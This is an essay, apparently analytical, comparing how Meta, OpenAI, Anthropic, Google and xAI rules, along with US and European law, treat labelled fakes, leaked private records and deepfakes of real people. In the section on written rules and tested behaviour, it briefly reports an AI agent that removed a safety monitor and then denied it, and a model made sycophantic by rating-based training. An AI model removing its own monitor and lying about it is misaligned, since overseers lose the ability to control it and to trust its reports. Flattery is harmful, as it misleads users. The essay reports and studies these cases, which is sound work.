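The article makes the same humiliating allegation about the same person with or without the disclaimer, and that person hasn't agreed to either version. The disclaimer changes only how likely readers are to believe the allegation, and Meta's permission depended on that alone. This is a disclaimer defence, like the one in Louisiana's law on intimate fakes.

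It is strange to apply such a rule to an allegation of sexually transmitted disease, because American law has traditionally treated a spoken accusation of this as so damaging that the victim need not prove financial loss. A disclaimer on text is also very easy to remove, since someone copying an article can leave out a sentence, whereas removing a watermark from a picture requires cropping or repairing the image. Text can also do harm. In the Average Joe experiments, written stories about invented scandals could plant false memories about as well as deepfakes did.

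The royal is a public figure. If Meta applied the same rule to private people, its assistant could also write the neighbour's confession. The rule doesn't apply to the medical records because nothing in them is false, so the patient would need some other rule for protection.

Instead of relying on disclaimers for sexual pictures, Meta's standards told the assistant to reject requests for Taylor Swift "completely naked" or with enormous breasts. If a user asked for Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, the assistant could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Kugler and Pace's survey respondents similarly distinguished sexual labelled fakes from nonsexual ones. However, the chlamydia article is also about somebody's sex life, so Meta seems to have been separating nudity from words rather than sexual subjects from other subjects.

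Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) quotes Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, on the difference between a platform letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself. She said that the law on this was unsettled, but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". She was puzzled mainly by another passage in Meta's rules, which let the assistant argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

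Her distinction weakens the case for the royal rule. Meta can say that leaving a user's labelled fake online tolerates someone else's speech, and that removing it would silence the user. If Meta's assistant declines to write the article, though, the user can still write it himself. Refusals could still narrow what people publish, because satirists increasingly write with these tools and the same refusal may be repeated across millions of conversations. That is a reason to help with satire, but the royal rule didn't require the article to be satirical or to have any other value.

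Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, removed passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised. Meta wouldn't comment on the royal example and declined to release the updated document, so outsiders can't tell whether the disclaimer rule is still in force. According to the document, acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rule set the limit of what Meta would tolerate and didn't tell the assistant to volunteer such articles.

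### What OpenAI's Model Spec protects

OpenAI publishes its instructions to its models in the Model Spec, and the October 2025 version gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Developers who build on the model can override developer-level defaults, and users can override user-level defaults by asking explicitly. These levels determine whether someone who wants to hurt the person depicted can override the rules that protect that person.

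| Clause, October 2025 | What it turns on | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether information is private or sensitive in its context | Nobody |
| Erotica and gore | The type of content, with exceptions for contexts such as news, art and science | OpenAI |
| Abuse | Whether the model is gratuitously abusive or negative towards someone | A user who asks explicitly |
| Lying | Whether the model misleads someone | A user who asks explicitly |
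| Transforming supplied material | Whether the user provided the content | Nobody |

A user can therefore have the model make things up, but can't have it look up someone's home address. In this version of the Spec, the privacy rule, which mostly protects true information, outranks the rule on truth.

OpenAI's privacy clause bars the model from responding to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is already online. The model can give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal mobile number. It should refuse to provide the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, even if someone has leaked them. For public figures, it can give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The test is based on effect, although OpenAI presumes harm from the kind of information instead of asking the model to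 predict what will happen to a particular employee.

The rule on sexual content is broader and makes fewer distinctions. It excludes erotica and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity outside suitable contexts. In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI says it is exploring a "grown-up mode" for adults while "drawing a hard line" against uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A company that bans all erotica can refuse both without a separate reason. Once it allows some erotica, it needs a reason to keep refusing these two, and falsehood can't be the reason for both because a sexual deepfake is fabricated while revenge porn is usually genuine.

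The abuse clause is the weakest of the protections. Under it, the model should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment and negativity towards individuals unless the user explicitly asks for them in a context that breaks no other rule. The exception works well in OpenAI's example, where a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him and gets jokes about his height and hairline. But if he asked for the same jokes about a colleague, he would be waiving a protection that belongs to the colleague.

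Other clauses partly fill this gap. The model should refuse to help a user taunt a child at school for being gay, because a root-level rule forbids hateful content about protected groups. It should also refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, under a rule about political manipulation. Neither rule protects the neighbour in the fake confession. He is protected if the user reveals an unlawful aim, such as blackmail. When the aim is unclear, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions and never to ask about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse, so the model would probably write the confession.

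OpenAI has a reasonable motive for that last instruction, since honest users dislike being questioned and dishonest ones would lie. But it means that a user who keeps quiet about his plans gets more help than one who mentions them, even though both pose the same risk to the neighbour.

### What a model asserts and what it makes for a user

The clause on lying would not stop the confession either. In OpenAI's example, a user writing a satirical article about the economy wants invented government statistics. The model can supply an unemployment rate of 2.3 per cent and attribute it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

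This example relies on the difference between asserting something and making something for a user. A model asserts a claim when it presents it as true, for example when it tells a user whether the neighbour has a criminal record. It makes something for a user when both understand that the words belong to a story, a parody, a speech or one side of a debate. ChatGPT's summary falsely accusing Mark Walters of embezzlement was an assertion, because the journalist had asked what a real lawsuit was about. If the journalist had asked for a short story about a crooked radio host named Mark Walters, ChatGPT could have written similar words without misleading him.

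The distinction is sensible, because a model that treated every invented sentence as a lie couldn't write a novel or help a student rehearse the opposing side. But it protects the user, who may not be the person who needs protection. The user with the fake confession knows it is fake, but the other parents may not know that when they receive it a week later without its first line.

OpenAI's satire example is about what the user expects, although its rule also says that the model should not mislead third parties, which might seem to include the parents. In a comment on developers' instructions, OpenAI says that the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", and adds that using the model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. This makes the customer, rather than the model, responsible for later deception.

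The honesty rule protects the patient even less. A summary of her medical records asserts what the records contain, so the rule requires it to be accurate, but an accurate summary exposes her. A model that garbled the diagnosis would break the rule and might accidentally do her less harm, though a false diagnosis could also hurt her if people believed it.

Any objection to either request must therefore be based on the rules about harm, privacy or consent. A model specification can contain strict honesty rules and still barely address fabricated content that a user has knowingly requested.

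### Leaked records and the person who uploads them

OpenAI's answer on the medical records depends mostly on who supplies them. Under the privacy clause, the model should refuse if a user asks it to find out what the patient was treated for. If he uploads the records himself, the model can probably summarise them, because the Spec makes an exception for limited requests to transform or analyse material that the user has directly provided, including summarising it. In one example, the model turns an alumni directory uploaded by a user into a spreadsheet of names, class years and telephone numbers. A link to the directory would not be enough, because the content has to come from the user.

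The argument for the exception goes roughly like this:

1. The user already has the content.
2. Transforming it therefore adds very little risk of harm.
3. Many simpler tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate the same material.
4. Refusing would block a lot of legitimate work, such as content moderation.
5. The model should therefore comply, and should assume that the user has permission to share the material.

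This is an argument about effect, but only about the extra effect of the model's help. It works for translating a paragraph but is much less convincing for ten thousand stolen pages, because a user can have the pages without knowing what is in them. A model that can read them all in a few minutes and list the patients who had psychiatric treatment gives him information he didn't have before. A spell-checker can't do that, so the third step supports spelling corrections better than summaries.

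Refusing every such request would also hurt people. The patient might upload the leaked file to find out what strangers can now read about her. A lawyer acting for the clinic's patients needs to know what the thief took, and a journalist might have records showing that a head of government hid a serious illness. The model receives much the same file and request from all of them. OpenAI concedes that the model will often lack the context to judge, and says it may use other measures, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

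The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so a model should still refuse a user who says he wants to blackmail the patient. It also covers information but not actions, so an agent, meaning a model that can send emails or use other software, couldn't use it to justify sending the summary to the patient's employer.

The exception seems to cover the former partner's nude photograph. If a man uploads the picture and asks the model to sharpen it, he is asking it to transform sensitive content that he supplied, and the model is meant to assume that he has the right to share it. OpenAI presumably doesn't want this result, given its strong opposition to revenge porn. But it states that opposition in a comment about future plans, while the assumption of permission appears in the section on the exception itself. OpenAI could say that the tasks listed there mostly concern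 text. It would be clearer to exclude intimate pictures of identifiable people from the exception, just as the Spec already excludes sexual content involving minors.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec and published the current version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The Model Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

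The new definitions separate honesty from harm fairly clearly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Honesty here concerns the model's own knowledge and conduct, so writing a fake confession that the user knows is fake doesn't violate it. The neighbour's interests fall under harm, or under care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

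Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to an earlier one, with the highest-level red lines unchanged. Those red lines include a commitment to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. The October 2025 clauses are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, although the company adjusted some defaults.

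Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root-level rules now puts more weight on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information, and less on preventing physical harm. He disliked the change, but it is mildly good news for the patient, because it puts a harm done with true information among the main reasons for having rules that nobody can override.

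The other relevant addition to the Spec calls for "contextual integrity" in how a model uses what it learned in earlier conversations, according to the German technology site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea, which is roughly that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate those expectations. In OpenAI's example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

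Disclosing the user's pregnancy is a problem because she told the model and not her colleagues, even though the information is true and disclosing it might not measurably harm her. The same reasoning counts strongly against the medical summary, since the patient gave those facts to a clinic and a stranger now has them. But the pregnant woman is the user, and OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in keeping her trust, while the patient isn't in the conversation. Extending the principle to the patient would narrow the exception for uploaded material, at least where the file looks stolen.

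Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this weakness, since hardly anyone would think the message should mention the pregnancy. Models and readers would have learned much more from an example in which a user uploads someone else's medical file.

### Does OpenAI's likeness clause turn on consent?

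OpenAI's usage policies also include a rule aimed at deepfakes. In the version that took effect in October 2025, customers may not use someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without that person's consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". The rule applies only if the person has not consented and the result could pass for real.

A man who clones his sister's voice for a prank call violates the clause unless she agreed. If she did, he complies even if the call fools the whole family. He probably also complies if he uses her voice in an obvious cartoon without asking her. The clause is therefore narrower than a consent-based rule, which would forbid unauthorised fakes that are plainly fake, and narrower than a rule against deception, which would forbid deceptive fakes that the person has approved. Some other rule would have to cover De Ruiter's extremist politician,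 who consents to a fake recording of himself in order to stir up ethnic tension.

The word "could" makes the clause broader than it first seems. A labelled video could still confuse people if the label is small or comes only at the end, as it did in the Flemish video of Trump, so a customer can't be sure a label will satisfy OpenAI. The clause also doesn't specify whose confusion counts.

This clause gives the neighbour little protection, because his confession is labelled and, as text, doesn't obviously use his likeness. He would have to rely on OpenAI's separate bans on harassment and defamation. The labelled nude is different, because the policies ban non-consensual intimate content regardless of authenticity. Like the platforms, OpenAI considers authenticity for ordinary fakes but not for intimate ones.

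OpenAI's usage policies protect the patient better than the 2025 Spec does. They forbid customers to distribute people's private or sensitive information without those people's authorisation, even if it is true. The same user might therefore get a summary from the model and then break OpenAI's rules by posting it. OpenAI can close his account at that point, but people may already have read the summary.

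### Anthropic's preference for judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude, explains that the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. One forbids sexual material involving children, but none covers fabricated content about adults, so most requests about real people call for judgment.

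The constitution sets a higher standard of honesty than OpenAI's 2025 Spec, and rules out even white lies. But its honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so role-play the user has set up, persuasive writing and arguing one side of a question don't count as lying. The labelled confession isn't a sincere assertion by Claude, so the honesty norms don't forbid it. Whether Claude should write it depends on the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm.

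Those parts list considerations without fixed weights, including how likely and how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available, and whether the risk falls only on people who have consented. Privacy is among the values Claude should take into account. The approach is mainly based on effects, with consent as one factor. Askell and colleagues also separate the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should consider, including third parties such as the neighbour and the patient.

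Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response to all of them. For the confession, that includes someone preparing a joke for the neighbour's birthday and someone conducting a feud. Refusing would probably be best, because the confession names a private person and a specific crime, and it reads well without its first line. Claude could offer to write the same confession for an invented character, which would serve the joker almost as well. If the supposed crime were stealing the last biscuit, Claude would have no reason to refuse, but a rule based on labels would treat both confessions the same way.

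The medical records would get similar treatment. A user who uploads a file that plainly came from a stolen database and asks about one named patient seems to be snooping, unlike one who wants to help affected patients understand what leaked. Anthropic's approach allows a model to treat these requests differently, whereas OpenAI's exception for uploaded material makes little distinction between them.

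Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than a rule. The neighbour can't know in advance whether Claude would write the confession, and if it did, he would struggle to show that it had broken any instruction. Askell and colleagues say that firm rules make the most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Sexual pictures of real people seem to meet all of these conditions, since users have a strong incentive to insist that the woman agreed.

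Anthropic's rule on sexual material is in its usage policy, which bans sexually explicit content whether or not it shows a real person. The version in effect since September 2025 also forbids using Claude to humiliate or harass individuals, spread deceptive information about them, or misuse private information such as health data without permission. The ban on humiliation doesn't depend on whether anyone is deceived, so it could apply to the labelled confession. The ban on misusing health data covers the patient's genuine records.

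### Google and xAI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans impersonating a person, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. This comes close to an explicit defence for impersonation that carries a disclaimer. A made-up confession that is labelled as invented seems to fall outside the ban, because the user has disclosed the invention and may not intend to deceive anyone. The user could still break a separate ban on harassment and bullying.

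Google forbids facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery whether or not it deceives anyone, so a disclosure doesn't make it acceptable. It also forbids violating people's privacy rights, for example by using personal data without consent where the law requires consent, which would cover many uses of the leaked records. The policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. The journalist with a head of government's medical file could appeal to the public-benefit exception, but the person who stole the clinic's records probably couldn't.

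The acceptable use policy that xAI adopted in January 2025 forbids depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". This rule depends on the type of content, and it states no exception for labelled content or for depictions made with the person's consent. The policy also forbids violating someone's privacy or right of publicity, a legal right to control certain uses, usually commercial, of one's name and likeness. The neighbour's confession isn't pornographic, private or commercial, so these clauses give him little protection.

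The word "pornographic" leaves out many less explicit pictures. It might not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act wouldn't either. In January 2026, after the uproar over Grok, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. That restriction is simple to apply because the system doesn't need to decide whether a picture is degrading or whether the person shown agreed. But it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves this way.

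### The two requests compared

The outcomes below are readings of the written rules, and several could go the other way if the user said more about his purpose.

| Document | Labelled confession by a private person | Summary of leaked medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's standards, 2025 | Allowed, if the royal example extends to private people | Outside the disclaimer rule |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | Probably allowed, unless the user shows an unlawful aim | Probably allowed if he uploads them, refused if the model must find them |
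| OpenAI's usage policies, 2025 | Outside the likeness clause, but may be harassment or defamation | Distributing it without authorisation is forbidden |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Depends on the likely harm | Depends on the likely harm |
| Anthropic's usage policy, 2025 | Forbidden if meant to humiliate or deceive | Forbidden if it misuses health data without permission |
| Google's policy, 2024 | Outside the impersonation clause, but may be harassment | Forbidden if it violates privacy rights, with a public-interest exception |
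| xAI's policy, 2025 | Not clearly covered | Forbidden if it violates privacy |

The confession is the less settled of the two. All the published policies restrict at least some uses of true private information, so none of these companies relies on truth alone. For invented text about a private person, most of them combine a loose rule about deception with a general ban on harassment. Much of this text falls under neither rule, probably including a single labelled confession that the user shows to one friend.

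### Written rules and tested behaviour

These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but the models often behave differently. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the Spec appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which is hard to reconcile with any rule on honesty. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. xAI already had a written ban on pornographic likenesses when Grok began digitally undressing women on X.

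*SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure the gap between companies' published specifications and their models' behaviour. It broke the specifications into individual statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had AI models judge whether the answers complied. The judges included each company's own models, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when judged by that company's other models. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The models are now old, and an AI judge can share the blind spots of the model it is judging, so the exact figure is weak evidence about today's systems.

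*SpecEval* also describes how a model's behaviour can depart from its developer's rules by accident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of signal could work against people outside the conversation, who can't rate the responses. A user who asks for a fake confession by his neighbour may well click thumbs up if he gets it, and may click thumbs down if the model refuses.

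A test of the rules on real people would need to vary one feature of a request at a time. Researchers could ask for the confession with and without its label, for a neighbour and then for a cabinet minister, and about a theft and then about something trivial. If the label changed the refusal rate much more than the seriousness of the accusation did, the model would in practice be following something like Meta's rule, whatever its maker had published. The medical records would need similar variations, including one in which the user says she is the patient.

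## Where does a rule about effect fail, and does consent do better?

Suppose the manager of a care home slaps a resident, a colleague records it on a phone, and a newspaper publishes the video. The manager loses her job, her neighbours stop speaking to her, and she becomes depressed. Because the video does her so much harm, an effect-based rule seems to count heavily against it, yet hardly anyone would want it taken down.

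The usual reply is to add an exception for matters of public concern, like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offences. The exception gives the right answer here, but it makes the rule depend partly on truth. Authenticity often affects whether the hurt a picture causes is acceptable, though it may not affect how much the picture hurts. The public needs this video because it shows what the manager did. An AI-generated video of the same scene would give families no information about the home, and nothing would justify her suffering.

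A defender of effect-based rules could instead reply that only some harms should count. On this view, the manager kept her neighbours' respect because they didn't know how she treated residents, so she has no complaint about losing it. That seems right, but only because the video is accurate, so this reply also relies on truth.

Courts can also interpret "public concern" broadly. In 2019 the Daily Mail published intimate photographs of Katie Hill, then a member of the US Congress, without her consent. She sued under California's law on such pictures, but in 2021 a Los Angeles judge dismissed her claim against the newspaper, reasoning that the pictures bore on her fitness for office because they allegedly showed her with a campaign aide and using a drug. The newspaper could have reported both allegations in words. A better exception would apply only when the public needs to see the picture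 itself. It would cover the slap but probably not the pictures of Hill.

### Harm that depends on who is hurt

A birthday cartoon about a man's weight may amuse him, or it may make him ill if he is recovering from an eating disorder. If the rule depends on his actual reaction, the cartoonist can't know beforehand whether she is allowed to draw it. If the rule depends on how an ordinary person would react, it doesn't protect him if he is unusually vulnerable.

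*Destined to Deceive*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review about political deepfakes, proposes that anyone who publishes a deepfake be liable for any harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen at the time. Liability would then depend on the publisher's conduct rather than the audience's gullibility, whereas the test in many election laws is whether a reasonable viewer would be fooled.

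The difference matters when someone aims a crude fake at people who are eager to believe it. Paul Gosar, a member of Congress, posted a fake photograph of Barack Obama shaking hands with a foreign leader. He later blamed "dim witted" people for believing it and said nobody had claimed it wasn't photoshopped. That explanation could be a defence under a reasonable-viewer test, but it would not help him much under the proposal, because the publisher of a political fake can usually predict that some supporters will believe it.

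The proposal is more lenient towards a video made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, in which Richard Nixon announces that the Apollo 11 astronauts are stranded on the moon. The video was convincing, but its makers published it to teach people about deepfakes, so they had little reason to expect harm. Someone who cut out the explanation and posted the clip as real could still be liable.

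Courts would weigh eight factors. Some of them are hard for an AI model to assess from a request alone.

| Factor in *Destined to Deceive* | What a model can tell from a request |
|---|---|
| Quality of the deepfake | A good deal |
| Where someone distributes it | Only what the user says |
| Who receives it | Only what the user says |
| Who posts it | Perhaps the user, but not later sharers |
| When it appears | Only roughly |
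| Whether it has a disclaimer | Yes, until someone removes it |
| What type of disclaimer it has | Yes, with the same limit |
| Whom it depicts, and doing what | Usually |

A test like this works well for the cartoon. The cartoonist isn't liable if she knew nothing of the man's illness, but a friend who knew about it and sent the cartoon to upset him might be. The test is also less speculative than the California and Hawaii election laws that courts struck down, because it requires that someone actually suffered harm.

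Under the effect rule in *Destined to Deceive*, the eight factors have no fixed weights, so a cautious satirist may struggle to predict what a court would decide and may publish nothing.

Foreseeability also doesn't separate acceptable harms from unacceptable ones. The newspaper could easily foresee what its video would do to the care home manager. *Destined to Deceive* avoids this problem by applying its test only to deepfakes, so a test of fabrication has already excluded honest reporting. For legal support, it cites Alvarez, the case about the false Medal of Honor claim, in which Justice Stephen Breyer noted that laws against false reports of terrorist attacks require foreseeable or very likely public harm. Those laws use foreseeable harm to narrow a ban on falsehood, so they don't show that it could replace falsehood as the test.

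Satire poses a similar problem for a rule about effect. A satirist who makes a politician look ridiculous foresees that voters may think less of the politician, and probably hopes they will. Under Hustler v. Falwell, that would not be enough for the politician to win damages for emotional distress in an American court. He would also have to show that the satire contained a false statement of fact, made knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

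### Powerful people who claim injury

A rule about effect becomes more useful to people with a lot to hide the more it relies on the complainant's account of her suffering. Politicians and companies can describe almost any effective criticism as an injury, often truthfully, and they can afford lawyers.

Some US states have tried to address this with laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits brought mainly to silence a critic. These laws let a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover legal costs. They help, but they can also work against victims. The Daily Mail used California's anti-SLAPP law to defeat Hill's claim, and the court then ordered her to pay more than $100,000 of the newspaper's costs.

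A more reliable safeguard is to limit the rule to a few kinds of content that nearly always injure people and rarely inform the public, such as intimate pictures and home addresses. A narrow rule like the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty is harder to misuse, but it doesn't cover unusual injuries, such as the harm from a fake video of a teacher shouting racist abuse.

### Fakes that injure somebody else

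Some fabrications do little or no harm to the person shown. Suppose a candidate's campaign releases a realistic AI video of him pulling a child out of a flood. He benefits from it and may have ordered it himself. The video wrongs the voters who believe it and the opponent who loses their votes.

A deepfake can also endanger other people more than the person it shows. In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told his soldiers to surrender to Russia. It insulted Zelenskyy, but the main danger was to soldiers who might have obeyed.

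A fake image may also depict no one. In May 2023, fake images of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and share prices briefly fell. *Destined to Deceive* points out that none of the US deepfake laws it reviewed would have covered these images, because all of them required a depicted person.

An effect-based rule could reasonably count effects on the public as well, but most of the harm in these examples comes from people believing something false. A clear label would remove most of the objection to the flood video, but not to a sexual deepfake. Extending an effect-based rule this far turns it into a truth-based rule that also requires harm, much like fraud law.

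### The liar's dividend

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, described a less direct injury in *Deep Fakes* (2019). As people learn that software can fabricate convincing recordings, someone caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Tesla's lawyers tried something similar in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The dead man's family relied on recorded statements by Elon Musk about the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software. The lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic, and argued that Musk, like many public figures, was often a target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling".

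*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested how well such denials work. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from text or video. Some then saw a response, written for the experiment, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician rallied supporters against opponents.

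Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They were largely ineffective among people who had seen it on video. This suggests that video still had much of its value as evidence, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video became cheap and common, and repeating them with today's tools could easily give a different result.

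Two other experiments help explain where the doubt comes from. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain different cuts of the BuzzFeed video in which Obama's image speaks an actor's words. The cuts without the explanation were more likely to make viewers unsure than to fool them, and unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more inclined to dismiss genuine political videos but no better at spotting fakes.

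An effect-based rule can do little about the general doubt that deepfakes create. Each one adds only a tiny amount, and the eventual beneficiary may be a politician who appears in none of them. No depicted person has a complaint about that doubt. A truth-based rule addresses the right problem, but it can make things worse if it relies mainly on warnings to be suspicious. Marks that help show a recording is genuine should do more good than general warnings that any video might be fake.

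### The dead

A fake of a dead man can't embarrass him, frighten him or get him fired, so a rule that counts only effects on the depicted person would apparently allow any fake of him.

One reply is to consider the effect on living relatives. After Claude Érignac, the prefect of Corsica, was murdered in 1998, the magazine Paris Match printed a photograph of his body in the street. His family objected, and French courts ordered the magazine to publish a statement that it had printed the photograph without their consent. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that order in 2007, largely because of the family's grief. The photograph was genuine and the murder was important news, so the effect on the family explains their objection better than truth does.

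This reply covers only people with relatives who care, and only while those relatives live. The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a stronger reply, that some interests outlive the person who had them. Someone who spends her life building an honest reputation has an interest in keeping it, and a lie told after her death can defeat that interest even though she feels nothing. Readers who found the private fake of a colleague wrong may accept this, since in both cases the wrong doesn't depend on anyone's experience. But it uses "effect" in about the broadest sense the word allows.

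Congress has also considered judging a fake by its effect on the public instead. A 2023 House bill, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, would have covered a fake of a dead person only if it was substantially likely to further a crime or improperly interfere with an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election, among other conditions. It would not have covered the Nixon video or a fake that merely degraded a dead person.

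AI video has made such degrading fakes common. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, at first let users freely generate videos of historical figures, and some users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI stopped the videos of King in October at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it not to use the person's likeness. That month Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. He had restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death, so others can respect a choice he made while alive. Most people leave no such instructions, so somebody else has to choose for them.

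### Consent as the deciding question

A consent-based rule doesn't require anyone to measure or predict injury, since the woman in the labelled fake only has to say that she didn't agree.

Requiring consent is popular. In an August 2025 survey described in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 per cent of Americans agreed that people should be protected from unauthorised AI replicas of their voice and appearance, and 75 per cent agreed that people should have a right to license their voice and likeness for AI training. One of the researchers concluded that the public prefers protection from harm to ownership rights. These answers are weak evidence for that, because the first question was about unauthorised use rather than harm, and the second was about training, a separate subject. The survey also had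 no question about whether a politician should be able to veto a parody, which is a difficult case for a consent-based rule.

American law already has a limited consent rule, the right of publicity. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The next year, the state's legislators required written consent before anyone used a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade. The portrait was genuine and didn't mock her, so a ban on falsehood or insults would not have helped. In 1953 a federal court made the right more like property in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over baseball players' photographs.

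The restriction to commercial use protects most news, biography and satire, but it also means the right doesn't stop a man from posting a deepfake of his neighbour for fun. Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, concludes that the European right gives broader protection than the American one, especially for posts on social media. The European right covers genuine pictures too, so it needs a strong exception for matters of public interest. In a 2004 case about magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco shopping and on holiday, the European Court of Human Rights asked mainly whether the pictures contributed to a debate of general interest. It found that they didn't and ruled for her. A minister photographed taking a bribe would lose, because that picture would contribute to such a debate.

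Courts also have to decide what counts as art. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that an artist needed permission to sell T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, because he had added too little to their likeness. Two years later, a caricature of two musicians as half-man, half-worm creatures passed the same test. The test suits drawings better than deepfakes, because a satirical deepfake reproduces a politician's face exactly and the joke is in what he does and says.

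### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual, famous or not, a federal right to control public use of any "digital replica" of their voice or appearance, including noncommercial use. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated version that is readily identifiable as the person. Either the person did not actually perform or appear in it, or it materially changes the fundamental character of a real performance.

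The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). A few senators had First Amendment worries but thought they could settle them before a full vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). The bill has not become law. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on 30 September when Blackburn brought it to the floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

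Under the committee's version, the woman in the labelled fake could claim at least $5,000 from the man who posted it, without proving any loss. He would be liable only if he knew that she hadn't authorised it or had deliberately avoided finding out. Labelling the picture as AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence.

The bill covers fewer cases than a pure consent-based rule. It doesn't cover the former partner's photograph, because the photograph is genuine, or the private fake of a colleague, because the maker never shows it to the public. The right depends on consent but applies only to fabricated images. Without that limit, the care home manager could have the newspaper's video removed.

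**The exceptions.** No permission would be needed for these uses:

- a genuine news, public affairs or sports report, if the replica is its subject or materially relevant to it
- a documentary or biographical portrayal, even partly fictionalised, unless it creates a false impression that the work is authentic and the person took part
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody that is "consistent with the public interest"
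- a fleeting or negligible appearance
- an advertisement for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to the work

None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit conduct. Under the bill, much as on the large platforms, authenticity can therefore matter for a documentary but not for pornography. A disclaimer wouldn't be a defence in itself, but a clear notice would presumably help a film-maker show that the film gave no false impression.

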